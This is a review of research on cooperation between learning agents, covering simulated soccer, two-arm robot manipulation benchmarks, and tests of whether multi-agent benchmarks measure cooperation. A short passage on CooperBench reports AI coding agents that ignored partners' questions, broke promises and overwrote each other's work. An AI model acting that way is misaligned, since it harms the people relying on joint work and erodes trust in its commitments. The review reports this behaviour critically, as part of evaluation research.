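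The arithmetic leaves out solo goals. If winning the ball, dribbling and shooting also succeed one time in ten each, a player scores alone once in 1,000 attempts, ten times as often as through the passing chain. The first goals therefore come from solo play, and the team can learn from them long before it can complete a series of passes. This would explain why the DeepMind players chased the ball first and passed later.

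Several results also show that simple dense rewards can lead to passing, despite a claim to the contrary. The 2019 players learned to pass with two dense rewards that ignored the teammate. In the humanoid study, Liu and colleagues added rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out, but these agents played worse than those with only the two simple rewards. They drove the ball towards the goal about 30% more slowly, and most other statistics hardly changed. Li and colleagues permanently switched off their dense rewards once the agents first won 75% of their games, and the fully trained agents still passed often.

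Naming the steps in advance can also be a mistake. Su and colleagues originally gave their robots a skill for receiving the ball, the third step in the chain. The robots stopped choosing it because stopping the ball and turning round took longer than dribbling or kicking the moving ball onward.

Hill's claims about individual skills are better supported. Su and colleagues' attackers won 98.3% of games against a stationary opponent when they could combine ready-made skills, and 37.5% when one network had to learn everything, including joint control. Humanoids trained without the drills rolled along the ground or fell on the ball to move it. Those trained with the drills and rewarded only for goals could score but could not get back up after a fall.

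Structuring training around easier games also helps. In *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021), a player learns with no opponent, then one against one, then two against two, each time competing with the experts from the previous stage. Li and colleagues varied the pitch, the goals, the ball's starting position and the team size. Their agents showed typical team play after about four hours of training on one consumer graphics card, which weakens Hill's claim that learning without a task hierarchy takes brute force. Hill reasonably counts this curriculum as support for structured learning, but none of its stages specifies a pass.

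Hill bases the argument on a review of seven works from 2024, with no new experiment. Hill left out work on joint-level control and favoured methods that need little computing power, so the sample was likely to show a trend away from large end-to-end systems.

The attacks that Song and colleagues saw in Google Research Football fit Hill's view better, since a dense reward for progress produced wins with little passing. The opponents may explain the difference. Song and colleagues' teams trained against a fixed scripted side that one good dribbler could beat. The DeepMind players, Li and colleagues' agents and Su and colleagues' robots all faced opponents that improved, so a solo run that worked at first could fail later. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also differ in their simulators, bodies and team sizes. Training the same team in the same simulator against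 a fixed and then an improving opponent would test it.

Soccer is best described as a sparse-reward task when a rule prevents a player from succeeding alone. Under the possession rule used by Chitnis and colleagues, a player who scores alone earns no reward, and three players trained only on the task reward failed.

### A rule for taking part, or free play

Unlike free play, the possession rule guarantees that every player takes part in each success. When passing appears in free play, the players have learned it because it increased their reward, at least against the opponents they trained with. Researchers have to check which part of the reward encouraged it, since a term like Su and colleagues' penalty for a nearby opponent can favour a pass that leads to no goal.

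The possession rule gives better evidence when players fail to cooperate, and free play gives better evidence when they succeed. Players who fail under the rule have not learned even minimal cooperation, whereas a free-play team that never passes may not have needed to, like the five-a-side teams that won nearly every match. A goal under the rule may involve only a token touch, but a long pass to a well-placed teammate in free play is hard to explain without some cooperation.

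Researchers could combine the two by keeping the possession rule and applying the free-play measures to successful attempts. They would record how far the ball travelled between players, how long each player had it, and how much each player's actions depended on where the others stood. Because the rule forces some exchange of the ball, they would have to compare these figures with those from attempts where a player touches the ball only to satisfy the rule.

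## Comparing trained policies on two-arm tasks, in simulation and on hardware

The simulated soccer players practised for billions of steps before they passed reliably. Researchers now rarely train two-arm robots that way. In most recent work, a person steers both arms through a task a few dozen times, and one network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Every recording shows the arms succeeding together, so training doesn't require a long search for a first joint success. The trained arms still fail to coordinate, for instance when one lets go of an object before the other has gripped it.

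### Two arms learning by trial and error

Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *DAIR*, trained two simulated arms by reinforcement learning and described two ways such pairs fail. In domination, one arm does all the work while the other stays idle. The domination rate is the busier arm's share of the two arms' total object-handling steps, so 50% is an even split. In conflict, the arms obstruct each other and may collide. The conflict rate is the share of steps in which the two grippers are closer than a set distance. Neither rate means much alone, because a pair can avoid conflict by leaving one arm idle.

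In two of the five tasks, one arm must hold a box lid or sliding door open against a spring while the other moves a block. Each arm had its own policy, whose input covered the whole scene, including the other arm's joints. The policies used attention, with each arm spreading a total weight of 1 over the arms and objects in the scene. DAIR adds a penalty for overlap between the two sets of weights. The overlap is 1 if both arms put all their weight on the block, and 0 if one puts all its weight on the block and the other on the lid.

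With a 0-or-1 reward, the penalty cut the conflict rate in the door task from 44% to 19%, though the figures varied widely across the three training runs. The domination rate fell only from 69% to 67%. An extra reward for opening the lid or door lowered the success rate in both tasks, another case of a dense reward hurting performance. Zhang and colleagues think the extra reward drew the arms into poor solutions.

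In their last task, the researchers locked the grippers shut, so the arms had to lift and turn a heavy bar by pressing on it from both sides. The arms learned this from a 0-or-1 reward with hindsight experience replay, without the ready-made grasp and lift skills that Chitnis and colleagues supplied in 2020. Hindsight replay can therefore be enough even for a heavy bar, at least when each arm sees what the other is doing.

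Trial-and-error results on Bi-DexHands, a suite of 20 tasks for two simulated hands, are harder to interpret as success rates. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the benchmark's designers reported rewards and normalised scores but no success rates. The code checks for success only in four catching tasks, where it tests whether the object is within 3 cm of the goal and ignores its orientation. Any success rate for Bi-DexHands in a later paper therefore comes from this check or from that paper's own definition.

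### Copying a person who moves both arms

Learning from recordings is called imitation learning. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where the sum runs over every recorded state $s$ and the action $a$ that the person took there. The formula contains no reward, so it makes no difference how rare success would be by chance. Random choices among the skills of Chitnis and colleagues lift the bar about once in 324 tries at best, whereas 50 demonstrations contain 50 lifts. The 0-or-1 signal now serves only to score the finished policy.

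The difficulty then lies in states that the person never visited, where the policy has no example of how to recover. More demonstrations cover more of these states. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *HandsOn* with a pair of simulated five-fingered hands. They trained the same model on increasingly large sets of demonstrations and tested each version 100 times.

| Demonstrations | Place a named ball in a bowl | Make three cuts with scissors |
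|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 1% |
| 50 | 23% | 11% |
| 100 | 31% | 13% |
| 200 | 65% | 18% |
| All (438 and 439) | 83% | 44% |

Neither curve had levelled off, so a low score after 50 demonstrations may reflect the amount of data more than what the method can learn.

The policies trained by imitation each use one network to reproduce recordings in which one person coordinated both arms. A high success rate therefore shows that the network can copy coordinated movement from new starting positions, but it is weak evidence about whether two learners could find that coordination themselves.

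### DuoBench

In *DuoBench* (2026), Jülg, Bien and colleagues compare imitation policies on eleven tasks for a pair of Franka arms with two-finger grippers. They sort the tasks by how the arms share the work.

- **Asymmetric support.** One arm makes the other's job possible. In Hinge-Chest, it holds a lid open while the other arm puts a cube in the chest. In Spring-Door, it holds a microwave door. In Pour-Marbles, each arm lifts a cup and one pours.
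- **Both arms on one object or structure.** The arms carry a pot by its two handles, tilt a maze until a ball reaches the goal, place two blocks on a balanced beam at the same moment, or join two blocks and fix them to a third.
- **Handoff.** One arm passes a cube, a box or a peg to the other. In Transfer-Gate, the box has to go through a ring on the way.
- **Parallel work.** In Bin-Sort, the arms put two cubes into two matching bowls.

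Bin-Sort does not require the arms to act together, because each could do its half with the other switched off. If the need to act together were the reason the policies fail, they should do better on Bin-Sort than on the other tasks.

For each task, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset recorded 50 demonstrations of about 12 seconds each. The researchers trained three policies on these demonstrations. ACT is a fairly small network that they trained from scratch, separately for each task. π0.5 and X-VLA are large vision-language-action models that other developers had already trained on images, text and robot data. The researchers trained these two further on all eleven tasks at once. All three are central policies, because each sets the joints of both arms. Each carries out one second of movement before it uses new camera images.

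### Pass rates and the bottleneck stage

Jülg and colleagues divide every task into stages. Hinge-Chest has three: open the lid or pick up the cube, have the lid open and the cube in hand together, and put the cube inside. An attempt's stage can rise but never fall. If $\kappa$ is the highest stage an attempt reaches, the pass rate of stage $k$ is

$$\rho_k = P(\kappa \ge k+1 \mid \kappa \ge k),$$

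the share of attempts that go on to the next stage among those that got as far as stage $k$. The success rate is the product of the pass rates, and the bottleneck is the stage with the lowest one.

ACT and π0.5 both succeeded at Hinge-Chest in 26.7% of 300 attempts. The published success rates, bottlenecks and average progress are enough to work out all three pass rates for each policy:

- ACT: $0.99 \times 0.39 \times 0.69 \approx 0.27$
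- π0.5: $0.56 \times 0.61 \times 0.78 \approx 0.27$

ACT nearly always opened the lid or picked up the cube, but in most attempts it never held the cube while the lid was open. π0.5 failed most often at the first stage, which one arm can do alone. The two policies therefore have the same score for different reasons, since ACT's main problem was combining two actions and π0.5's was starting the task. π0.5's later pass rates may be slightly inflated, because they come only from the 56% of attempts that passed the first stage, and those probably had easier starting positions.

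The table gives the success rate over 300 simulated attempts, followed by the bottleneck and its pass rate.

| Task | ACT | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge-Chest | 26.7%; lid and cube, 0.39 | 26.7%; lid or cube, 0.56 | 12.0%; lid and cube, 0.37 |
| Spring-Door | 22.3%; door and box, 0.33 | 19.7%; door and box, 0.39 | 13.7%; door and box, 0.37 |
| Pour-Marbles | 0.3%; pour all, 0.23 | 0%; pour all, 0 | 0%; put cups down, 0 |
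| Carry-Pot | 54.0%; grasp and lift, 0.55 | 26.0%; grasp and lift, 0.30 | 12.3%; grasp and lift, 0.14 |
| Ball-Maze | 8.0%; ball to goal, 0.09 | 5.0%; ball to goal, 0.06 | 2.0%; ball to goal, 0.02 |
| Block-Balance | 0%; grasp blocks, 0 | 0%; grasp blocks, 0 | 0%; let go, 0 |
| Join-Blocks | 2.3%; connect, 0.06 | 0%; attach to wall, 0 | 0%; attach to wall, 0 |
| Transfer-Cube | 10.0%; pick up, 0.20 | 13.0%; pick up, 0.47 | 9.3%; pick up, 0.33 |
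| Transfer-Gate | 42.7%; pick up, 0.59 | 23.3%; pick up, 0.49 | 26.3%; pick up, 0.51 |
| Transfer-Reorient | 0.3%; insert, 0.01 | 1.3%; insert, 0.04 | 0%; insert, 0 |
| Bin-Sort | 0.7%; second pick-up, 0.09 | 1.7%; second pick-up, 0.16 | 1.0%; second pick-up, 0.21 |

Bin-Sort was among the tasks the policies did worst on, although it is the only one that needs no joint action. Failed grasps explain much of this. In Transfer-Cube, ACT picked up the cube in 20% of attempts, π0.5 in 47% and X-VLA in 33%. If two independent pick-ups succeeded at the same rates, the policies would pick up both cubes in 4%, 22% and 11% of attempts, and would still have to place them. Jülg and colleagues add that the demonstrations of Bin-Sort differ in which cube goes first, which makes them harder to copy. The researchers also based each task's time limit on its demonstrations, and Bin-Sort's were the shortest,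 so a policy that misses a cube may have little time to try again.

In 17 of the 33 combinations of task and policy, the bottleneck is a stage that requires a new grasp. Jülg and colleagues distinguish Carry-Pot and Ball-Maze from the other tasks because their bottleneck comes when both arms move one object. This is clear for Ball-Maze, where the arms usually hold the board but fail to steer the ball. It is less clear for Carry-Pot, because one stage covers both grasping the two handles and lifting, so a gripper that misses the second handle counts as a failed lift. The apparent bottleneck can therefore depend on how a task is divided into stages.

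Coordination also lowered success in the handoff tasks. After picking up the cube in Transfer-Cube, ACT completed the rest of the task half the time, and the other two policies each did so 28% of the time. In Transfer-Gate, where the ring forces the arms to meet in one place, the rates were 72% for ACT and 48% and 52% for the other two. These higher rates support the researchers' view that a predictable meeting point makes a handoff easier.

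ACT had a separate network for each task, trained for 150,000 steps, while the much larger π0.5 and X-VLA each had 40,000 training steps for all eleven tasks. ACT's lead over them on several tasks therefore does not show that it coordinates better.

### The same tasks on real arms

Jülg and colleagues rebuilt one task from each category with 3D-printed objects, recorded 50 new demonstrations for each, and tested every policy 15 times, so a single success changes the success rate by about 7 percentage points.

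| Task | ACT: simulated, real | π0.5: simulated, real | X-VLA: simulated, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge-Chest | 26.7%, 0% | 26.7%, 0% | 12.0%, 0% |
| Ball-Maze | 8.0%, 7% | 5.0%, 0% | 2.0%, 20% |
| Transfer-Cube | 10.0%, 0% | 13.0%, 40% | 9.3%, 0% |
| Bin-Sort | 0.7%, 7% | 1.7%, 20% | 1.0%, 0% |

On real arms, the policies succeeded in 14 of 180 attempts. Hinge-Chest, the task with the highest success rate of the four in simulation, had no successes in 45 attempts. The individual figures are rough because there were so few attempts. For example, the 95% interval around π0.5's 40% result runs from 20% to 64%.

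According to Jülg and colleagues, simulation identifies the right bottlenecks even when it gets the success rates wrong. The bottleneck was the same stage in simulation and on hardware in nine of the twelve combinations, which supports their claim, but 15 attempts are too few to locate some of these stages. For example, X-VLA's average progress on the real Transfer-Cube corresponds to picking up the cube in only one attempt. That attempt failed at the next stage, so the next stage was counted as the bottleneck, even though the other 14 attempts failed to pick up the cube.

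Adding the simulated demonstrations to the real ones did not close the gap. Success on hardware rose from 3% to 7% for ACT and stayed at 15% for π0.5 and 5% for X-VLA. No policy opened and filled the real chest.

### RoboTwin 2.0 by type of task

RoboTwin 2.0 is a larger simulated benchmark with 50 tasks for two arms. *Duo* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tasks by how the arms move in the demonstrations. One arm does the work in 27, the arms take turns in 13, and they move together in 10. An average over all 50 tasks therefore mostly measures one-arm skill.

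*Action-Geometry Prediction with 3D Geometric Prior for Bimanual Manipulation* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores by group for 32 of the tasks. In the selection tasks, the policy picks the better-placed arm to do the job. In the synchronised tasks both arms work at once, and in the sequential tasks they work in steps. Each policy learned from 100 machine-generated demonstrations per task, and each score is the average of three training runs with 100 test attempts each.

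| Policy | Selection (16 tasks) | Synchronised (8 tasks) | Sequential (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 34.1% | 32.4% | 29.4% |
| Diffusion Policy, from camera images | 44.4% | 37.1% | 33.6% |
| DP3, from 3D point clouds | 61.2% | 45.1% | 36.0% |
| Xu and colleagues' policy | 63.2% | 51.3% | 50.4% |

All four policies did best on the selection tasks, though ACT's margin was less than five points. Scores varied far more within each group of tasks than between groups. The strongest policy scored from 25% to 93% on selection tasks, 21% to 82% on synchronised tasks, and 2% to 95% on sequential ones.

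The groups also do not separate tasks that need both arms from tasks that do not. Many of the synchronised tasks, such as picking up two bottles or placing two shoes, are two one-arm jobs done at once. Among the sequential tasks, passing a block from one arm to the other needs both arms, but a single arm with enough reach could stack bowls.

Xu and colleagues also tested their policy on real arms, with 50 demonstrations and 20 attempts per task. It succeeded in 80% of attempts at placing an empty cup, a selection task that needs only one arm. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at scanning an object, and in 20% each at placing two shoes and hanging a mug. One task is too few to represent all one-arm work, but the difference is in the same direction as in simulation.

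### Higher scores since mid-2026

By the second half of 2026, the best policies had nearly solved RoboTwin 2.0. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) reports an average success rate of 94.3%, and *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) reports 94.6% in plain scenes and 93.0% in scenes with random clutter, lighting and table height. On individual tasks, the policy in *ZimaBlue* (2026) lifted a pot with two arms in 99.5% of attempts, passed a block from one arm to the other in 98%, and handed over a microphone in 99%. Policies can clearly succeed at tasks that require two arms at the same moment.

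Much of the gain comes from more varied demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues trained policies on 50 plain demonstrations per task. *Riemann-1.0* describes a set that adds 500 randomised ones. In randomised scenes, π0.5 scored 46.0% with the smaller set and 76.8% in the comparison accompanying the larger one. Fast-WAM, a model that predicts future images as well as actions, went from 1.9% to 91.8%. Different teams ran these tests, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a 90-point gain.

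Changes to the network help too. Most policies combine both arms' movements at each future time step into one token, the unit that the network's attention works on. Zhou and colleagues give each arm its own token, so that one arm's planned movement can depend directly on the other's. This raised the average success rates of four existing policies by 1.1 to 12.6 points.

In plain scenes, the policy that gained most improved by 14.3 points on the ten tasks where the arms move together and, judging from the overall figure, by about 9 points on average on the other 40. In randomised scenes, the gains were 16.5 and roughly 14.7 points respectively. Most of the other 40 tasks use one arm, so better coordination can account for only part of the improvement.

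The same research group found much lower scores on RoboDojo, a newer simulated two-arm benchmark with 42 tasks. The best policy, π0.5, scored 6.9%. A score near 94% on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a high score on another.

On real arms, Zhou and colleagues' policy handled soft parcels correctly in 90.0% of attempts and rigid parcels in 83.8%, and it folded a box and packed a toy in 40.0%. It beat π0.5 on all three tasks. In the parcel tasks, the arms pass a parcel between them only when it lies label-side down, so the scores mix one-arm and two-arm attempts. Box packing, in which both arms hold the same object, was the hardest. The training data for rigid parcels grew to 32 hours, nearly 200 times the ten minutes that DuoBench gives for each task.

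### Two arms or precision

HandsOn has the widest range of tasks for studying why some scores stay low. Luo and colleagues collected 18,000 human demonstrations using two simulated hands with 20 joints each, and tested eight policies 100 times on each of 50 tasks. The best policy's average score was 29.1%. People had completed every task in the simulator, so all of them are possible.

In Lift Carton, the hands must support the carton from opposite sides and keep it in the air for three seconds. The eight policies succeeded in 8% to 73% of attempts, close to their range of 18% to 72% for placing a cup on a plate, which takes one hand. They connected a charger and its cable in only 0% to 1% of attempts, but they also succeeded in only 0% to 10% of attempts at stacking blocks, which needs one hand at a time. Of these four tasks, the two with low scores require more precision than the two with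 high scores, but not more hands.

Luo and colleagues grouped all 50 tasks by the hand skill that decides success. The six precision tasks, such as inserting a peg, averaged 2.2% success, compared with 34.9% for picking up, moving and putting down objects. After adjusting for the number of demonstrations and how long a person takes to do the task, the precision tasks were still about 25 percentage points lower. The analysis has no term for whether a task needs both hands, so it does not measure that effect.

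In RoboTwin 2.0, Xu and colleagues' policy stacked two bowls in 95.3% of attempts and two blocks in 32.0%. The routine is much the same, but a bowl slides into place and a block has to land squarely. In DuoBench's Transfer-Reorient, the pass rate is near zero at the stage where one arm puts a peg into a socket after the other has let go. A bad handoff could still be the cause, since it fixes the peg's angle in the gripper. *Coordi-pi* (2026) raises the average success rate on five two-hand tasks from π0.5's 31.9% to 51.3% by giving each hand its own tokens, but it reaches only 7.3% on its assembly task, which the paper attributes to the precise contact and insertion required.

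Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-6, a general-purpose model that chose hand positions and finger angles from camera images without demonstrations of the tasks. It failed all 60 attempts at the precision tasks but lifted the carton in 4 of 10 attempts, so lifting an object with two arms does not always require demonstrations or trial and error.

But some of HandsOn's failures do come from coordination. In Set Dual Knobs, each hand turns a knob to a given angle, and both knobs have to be within 5° of their targets at the same time. Across 800 attempts, the left knob reached its target in 411 and the right in 416. Both reached their targets at some point in 219 attempts, close to the roughly 214 expected if the hands succeeded independently. But both were on target at the same time in only 38, and 5 attempts succeeded. When the first knob reached its target, the other was typically 64° from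 its own. The hand that got there first usually kept turning and overshot within a third of a second.

Overshooting comes partly from imprecise control of one hand, but it makes the attempt fail because the other hand is late. Better control of either hand or better timing between them would help.

In Pass Block, both hands held the block in 367 attempts, and the receiving hand took it over in 188. In the other 179, the giving hand let go too soon, and the block fell in 175 of them, typically 0.3 seconds after the release. The policies in this test act for about 0.5 to 1 second between camera readings, so they often have no chance to catch a slipping block. This may partly explain why handoffs fail even after hundreds of demonstrations.

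The evidence suggests that precision explains most of the scores near zero, and that timing between the arms explains some of the losses on tasks where each arm can do its own part. A direct test would use the same plug and socket in two versions of a task, one with the socket fixed to the table and one with the second hand holding it. Any drop in score from the first version to the second would be due to needing the second hand.

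For HandsOn, Luo and colleagues published videos of trained policies running on physical hands but did not count successes, so the videos can't be used to compare success rates.

### A separate controller for each arm

Work on separately controlled arms has continued alongside these single-network policies, and some of it now uses demonstrations too.

*DyDexHandover* (2025) models a two-arm robot as two agents that learn handovers by multi-agent reinforcement learning. Sun and Firoozi apply this two-agent approach to imitation learning. Each arm has its own policy and wrist camera, and the two share an overhead camera. At each step, each arm sends the other a short message containing its joint positions, whether its gripper is closed, its planned path, and a score for whose turn it is to act. On 15 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, their method did about as well as large single-network policies, and it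 held up better when one arm's sensor failed or its movement lagged. *Distilling Collaborative Dynamics into Latent Space for Implicit Coordination* (2026) studies a harder setting where the robots exchange no messages and share no camera, so each must infer from its own view what its partner is doing.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison of network designs suggests that policies do worse when they process the two arms separately. Their shared network, with one token per arm, succeeded more often than versions that generated each arm's movements separately. When they blocked attention between the arms in a trained policy, success dropped substantially. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network trained with a connection usually does badly when that connection is removed, whether or not it carried information about coordination. Sun and Firoozi show that sending a few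 numbers between the arms at each step can replace much of that connection.

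## Tests of whether a benchmark measures cooperation

Two agents can succeed together without cooperating if each has memorised a part or one does nearly all the work. Researchers can test for this by removing, for example, the agents' view of the scene, one of the agents, or information that one of them needs, and measuring how far the score falls. They can also leave the task unchanged and count how often the agents get in each other's way.

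### Agents that cannot see

In the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, every battle on a given map began with the same units in the same places, so moves that won once would often win again. *SMACv2: An Improved Benchmark for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents trained with access to the time step, but not to the positions of enemies or teammates, still won on some maps. A high win rate on those maps was therefore weak evidence that the units reacted to one another.

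SMACv2 randomises starting positions and unit types, which makes a memorised sequence of actions much less useful. A unit has to respond to what it observes in the battle, but it may still ignore its teammates.

In 2019, Chitnis and colleagues ran something close to a blind test on two-arm tasks. Their skill table worked without using the state, so on those tasks the two arms need to observe the state only for settings such as where to grasp, not for choosing skills.

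Blind agents can still act jointly, much as two people can lift a table with their eyes shut if they count to three. When blind agents succeed at a task, this shows that neither has to respond to its partner during the task. A more precise test would hide only the partner from each agent. The soccer researchers' measure of how much a teammate's position influences a player comes close to this.

A test that removes images can easily miss its target if the models get the same information as text. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that plan for teams of simulated household robots. On 240 tasks, four models succeeded 42.3% of the time without camera images and 40.6% with them. But even without images, the models received text listing the available actions, the results of earlier actions and live progress towards each goal. This made the images redundant, so the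 run shows that vision was not what limited the models. A real blind test would also have to remove the progress report.

### Counting conflicts and idle agents

Cardei and colleagues compare teams by four aspects of their behaviour: interference between agents, joint completion of tasks, participation, and efficiency. What they count for each depends on the environment.

Their main testbed, STAT, is a map with jobs scattered over it. Each free agent picks a job, travels to it and works there for a fixed time. If several agents pick the same job at the same step, the nearest one gets it and the others stand idle for that step. With $n_t(j)$ for the number of agents that pick job $j$ at decision point $t$, the number of conflicts is

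$$K_t = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[n_t(j) > 1],$$

which is the number of jobs that more than one agent picked. The researchers also count the agents left idle, $F_t$, and the different jobs that agents end up with, $D_t$. Suppose five agents are free.

| Jobs the five agents pick | Conflicts | Idle agents | Different jobs assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
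| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Counting only conflicts ranks the last team above the second, even though four of the last team's five agents wasted the step. Counting idle agents ranks the two teams correctly.

The researchers compared nine learning methods on nine versions of the task, for a total of 276 pairs. In 121 pairs, the two methods' average total rewards differed by at most 1%. In 31 of these, one method had at least twice as many conflicts as the other, and in 38, one had at least twice as many idle agents.

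MAA2C trains separate policies with a central critic, while in independent Q-learning each agent learns alone. On a large map with five agents and 50 jobs, they earned nearly equal scores of 2,672 and 2,675. But independent Q-learning left 0.218 agents idle per decision point, more than six times as many as MAA2C (0.033).

The rewards hardly differ because a conflict wastes little time here. An agent spends about 26 steps on each job, mostly travelling, and losing a conflict delays it by one step. Two real robots might discover the conflict only after both had driven to the same place, and the same difference in behaviour would then waste much more time.

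Adding agents increased interference. When the team grew from three agents to five, with 12 jobs on the same map, the number of idle agents per decision point rose for every method tested at both sizes. For MAPPO it rose from 0.165 to 0.269. The five agents finished in about 21 steps instead of 29, yet their total reward fell slightly, from 513 to 507, because each agent loses a point at every step in which it does not complete a job. Judged by reward alone, the larger team would seem to have done worse.

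Going from five agents to nine on a larger map raised the reward for every method. For the independent learners, conflicts per decision point rose only slightly, from 0.164 to 0.173, while idle agents nearly doubled, from 0.328 to 0.615. As in the table above, more agents were choosing the same jobs.

Cardei and colleagues also report that the number of different jobs assigned per agent falls as the team grows. This measure adds little, because its published values match the rate of finished jobs divided by the number of agents. Each job goes to one agent and is done once, so the two measures are nearly the same.

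One agent could do every job in STAT, given enough time, so the conflict counts measure how well agents divide up work that they could do separately. The "-coop" version of Level-Based Foraging tests joint action more directly. In that version, MAPPO collected 98.4% of the possible reward and independent Q-learning collected 99.4%. But 53% of MAPPO's attempts to load food failed, compared with 19% for independent Q-learning, which also collected food 16% faster.

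An attempt to load food can fail in two ways. Cardei and colleagues call it a synchronisation failure when the agents next to the food are strong enough together but do not all load. These made up only 3.4% of MAPPO's loading attempts. In most of the failures, an agent tried to load before its partner had arrived, which does no harm if it would have been waiting anyway but would lose reward in the "-pen" version.

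The researchers also tested three agents, but on a bigger grid with more food and without the "-coop" rule, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show the effect of adding a third agent. The three-agent runs show how a process measure can mislead. With a full view of the grid, QMIX had the lowest rate of failed loads, 21%, but collected an average of only 0.16 food items out of three. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO's robots almost never blocked each other but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. IPPO's robots blocked each other 14 times as often, as a share of attempted moves, but made 2.71 deliveries. Like DAIR's conflict rate, these rates need to be reported with a measure of finished work.

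### One agent doing both jobs

The solo baseline is the simplest check. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) applies it to 652 programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. Each task is to add two features that touch overlapping code. In the paired condition, two copies of a language model each write one feature in a separate copy of the code, and can send each other messages. The researchers then merge the two versions and run the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one copy of the model writes both.

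| Model | Solo successes | Paired successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

The paper reports a paired success rate of 25% for the two leading models, about half their solo rate. Across all five models, pairs had 46% fewer successes than solo agents.

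CooperBench's tasks do not need a second agent even in the soft sense, since a team does worse than one agent. The benchmark therefore measures how much worse agents do when they split a job, which is useful for anyone who runs several coding agents on one project. It does not test whether agents can do together what neither could do alone.

Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent brought its own feature, as in the paired runs, the job grew with the team. In that case, the pairs' success rate implies that each feature succeeds about 83% of the time, assuming features succeed independently. That would give 57% for three features and 47% for four even if coordination got no harder. The measured drop is larger. Running one agent on the same three or four features would show how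 much of the drop comes from teamwork.

The gap between one agent and a pair has since narrowed. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reran its full set of tasks with GPT-5.5. One agent passed 56% of the tasks, and a pair that could also share code through Git passed 51%. A team with a lead agent, a second member, a shared task list and a shared notepad passed 61%. The lead merged both features and kept working for about two minutes after the other agent had finished, so it was rather like a solo agent that starts with half the work done.

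The team's advantage over one agent is small. If the 16 tasks missing from the team's total count as failures, its lead shrinks from about 6 percentage points to 4. On a subset of 50 tasks, CooperBench (2026) reports that a team succeeded on 58% and one agent on 56%, a difference of one task.

The tasks themselves are also a problem. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded 183 of the 652 as broken. Their system, in which agents turn past failures into rules that the software enforces, passed 371 of the remaining 469. That is 79% of the tasks they kept but 57% of the full set, so scores from before and after the exclusion are not comparable. On 47 tasks where they could compare conditions with the same model, a single agent passed 26, an ordinary pair again passed half as many (13), and a pair using Relic passed 28, which is not clearly better than the single agent.

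In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), CooperBench's senior author, Diyi Yang, calls social intelligence the key bottleneck, and the article says that better prompting won't solve the problem. The evidence includes pairs of agents that ignored questions, broke promises or overwrote each other's work.

But trouble merging code could explain the May results at least as well as a lack of cooperative skill. In 72% of the failures by pairs sharing code through git, no tests ran, usually because the merged code would not load. In 32% of all pairs, both agents submitted identical code, having copied each other until one feature was lost. Giving one agent the job of merging closed the gap without any training in cooperation. The January design also kept the agents from seeing each other's code, which would hinder even programmers who cooperate well.

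A solo baseline can also be unfairly weak. In another experiment, Du and colleagues compared one agent with teams of eight on longer software projects, with the same number of scheduling steps for all. The single agent completed 8% of the groups of requirements and the Relic team completed 20%. But the team used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so part of its lead may come from doing more work. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same number of tokens.

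### Withholding information from part of the team

A designer can ensure that a task needs a partner by giving each agent only part of what the job requires. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) does this for office and programming work. A Planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit any files. An Executor edits the files but sees only a short brief. A Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence, then approves or rejects the result. Each agent runs in its own container, and the operating system blocks access to everything else.

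The researchers run the same tasks under several conditions. In the solo condition, one agent has every permission. In the restricted condition, one agent has only the Executor's. They express the value of the team as

$$\text{TNI} = \frac{S_{\text{team}} - S_{\text{restricted}}}{\max(0.05,\; S_{\text{solo}} - S_{\text{restricted}})},$$

where each $S$ is a score and TNI stands for Teamwork Necessity Index. If the restricted agent scores 0.2, the solo agent 0.6 and the team 0.5, the index is 0.75, so the team has recovered three quarters of what the missing requirements cost.

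The restricted condition is like having one arm try to lift the heavy bar. It tests whether the barrier makes the Planner necessary, because an Executor that can guess the requirements doesn't need one. The solo condition is more like Zhang and Kambhampati's all-in-one "super agent".

Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 13 models tested on 90 tasks, passed 34 as a team and 32 alone. Some models gained much more from working as a team, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose pass rate rose by 20 percentage points, and GPT-5.4, whose rate rose by 15.6. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate fell by 4.4. In a separate test of Gemini-3 Flash on 155 tasks, the team's average score was only 0.5 points above the solo agent's. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks where the solo agent scored lowest, but 7 to 10 points lower on the three fifths where the solo agent scored highest.

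The researchers conclude that teams help when a single agent struggles. Some of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference, because they sorted the tasks by solo score and then subtracted that same score from the team's. Unlucky solo runs put tasks in the bottom group, where almost any second attempt looks like an improvement, and lucky runs put tasks in the top group. Sorting by one set of solo runs and comparing the team's scores with another set would remove this effect.

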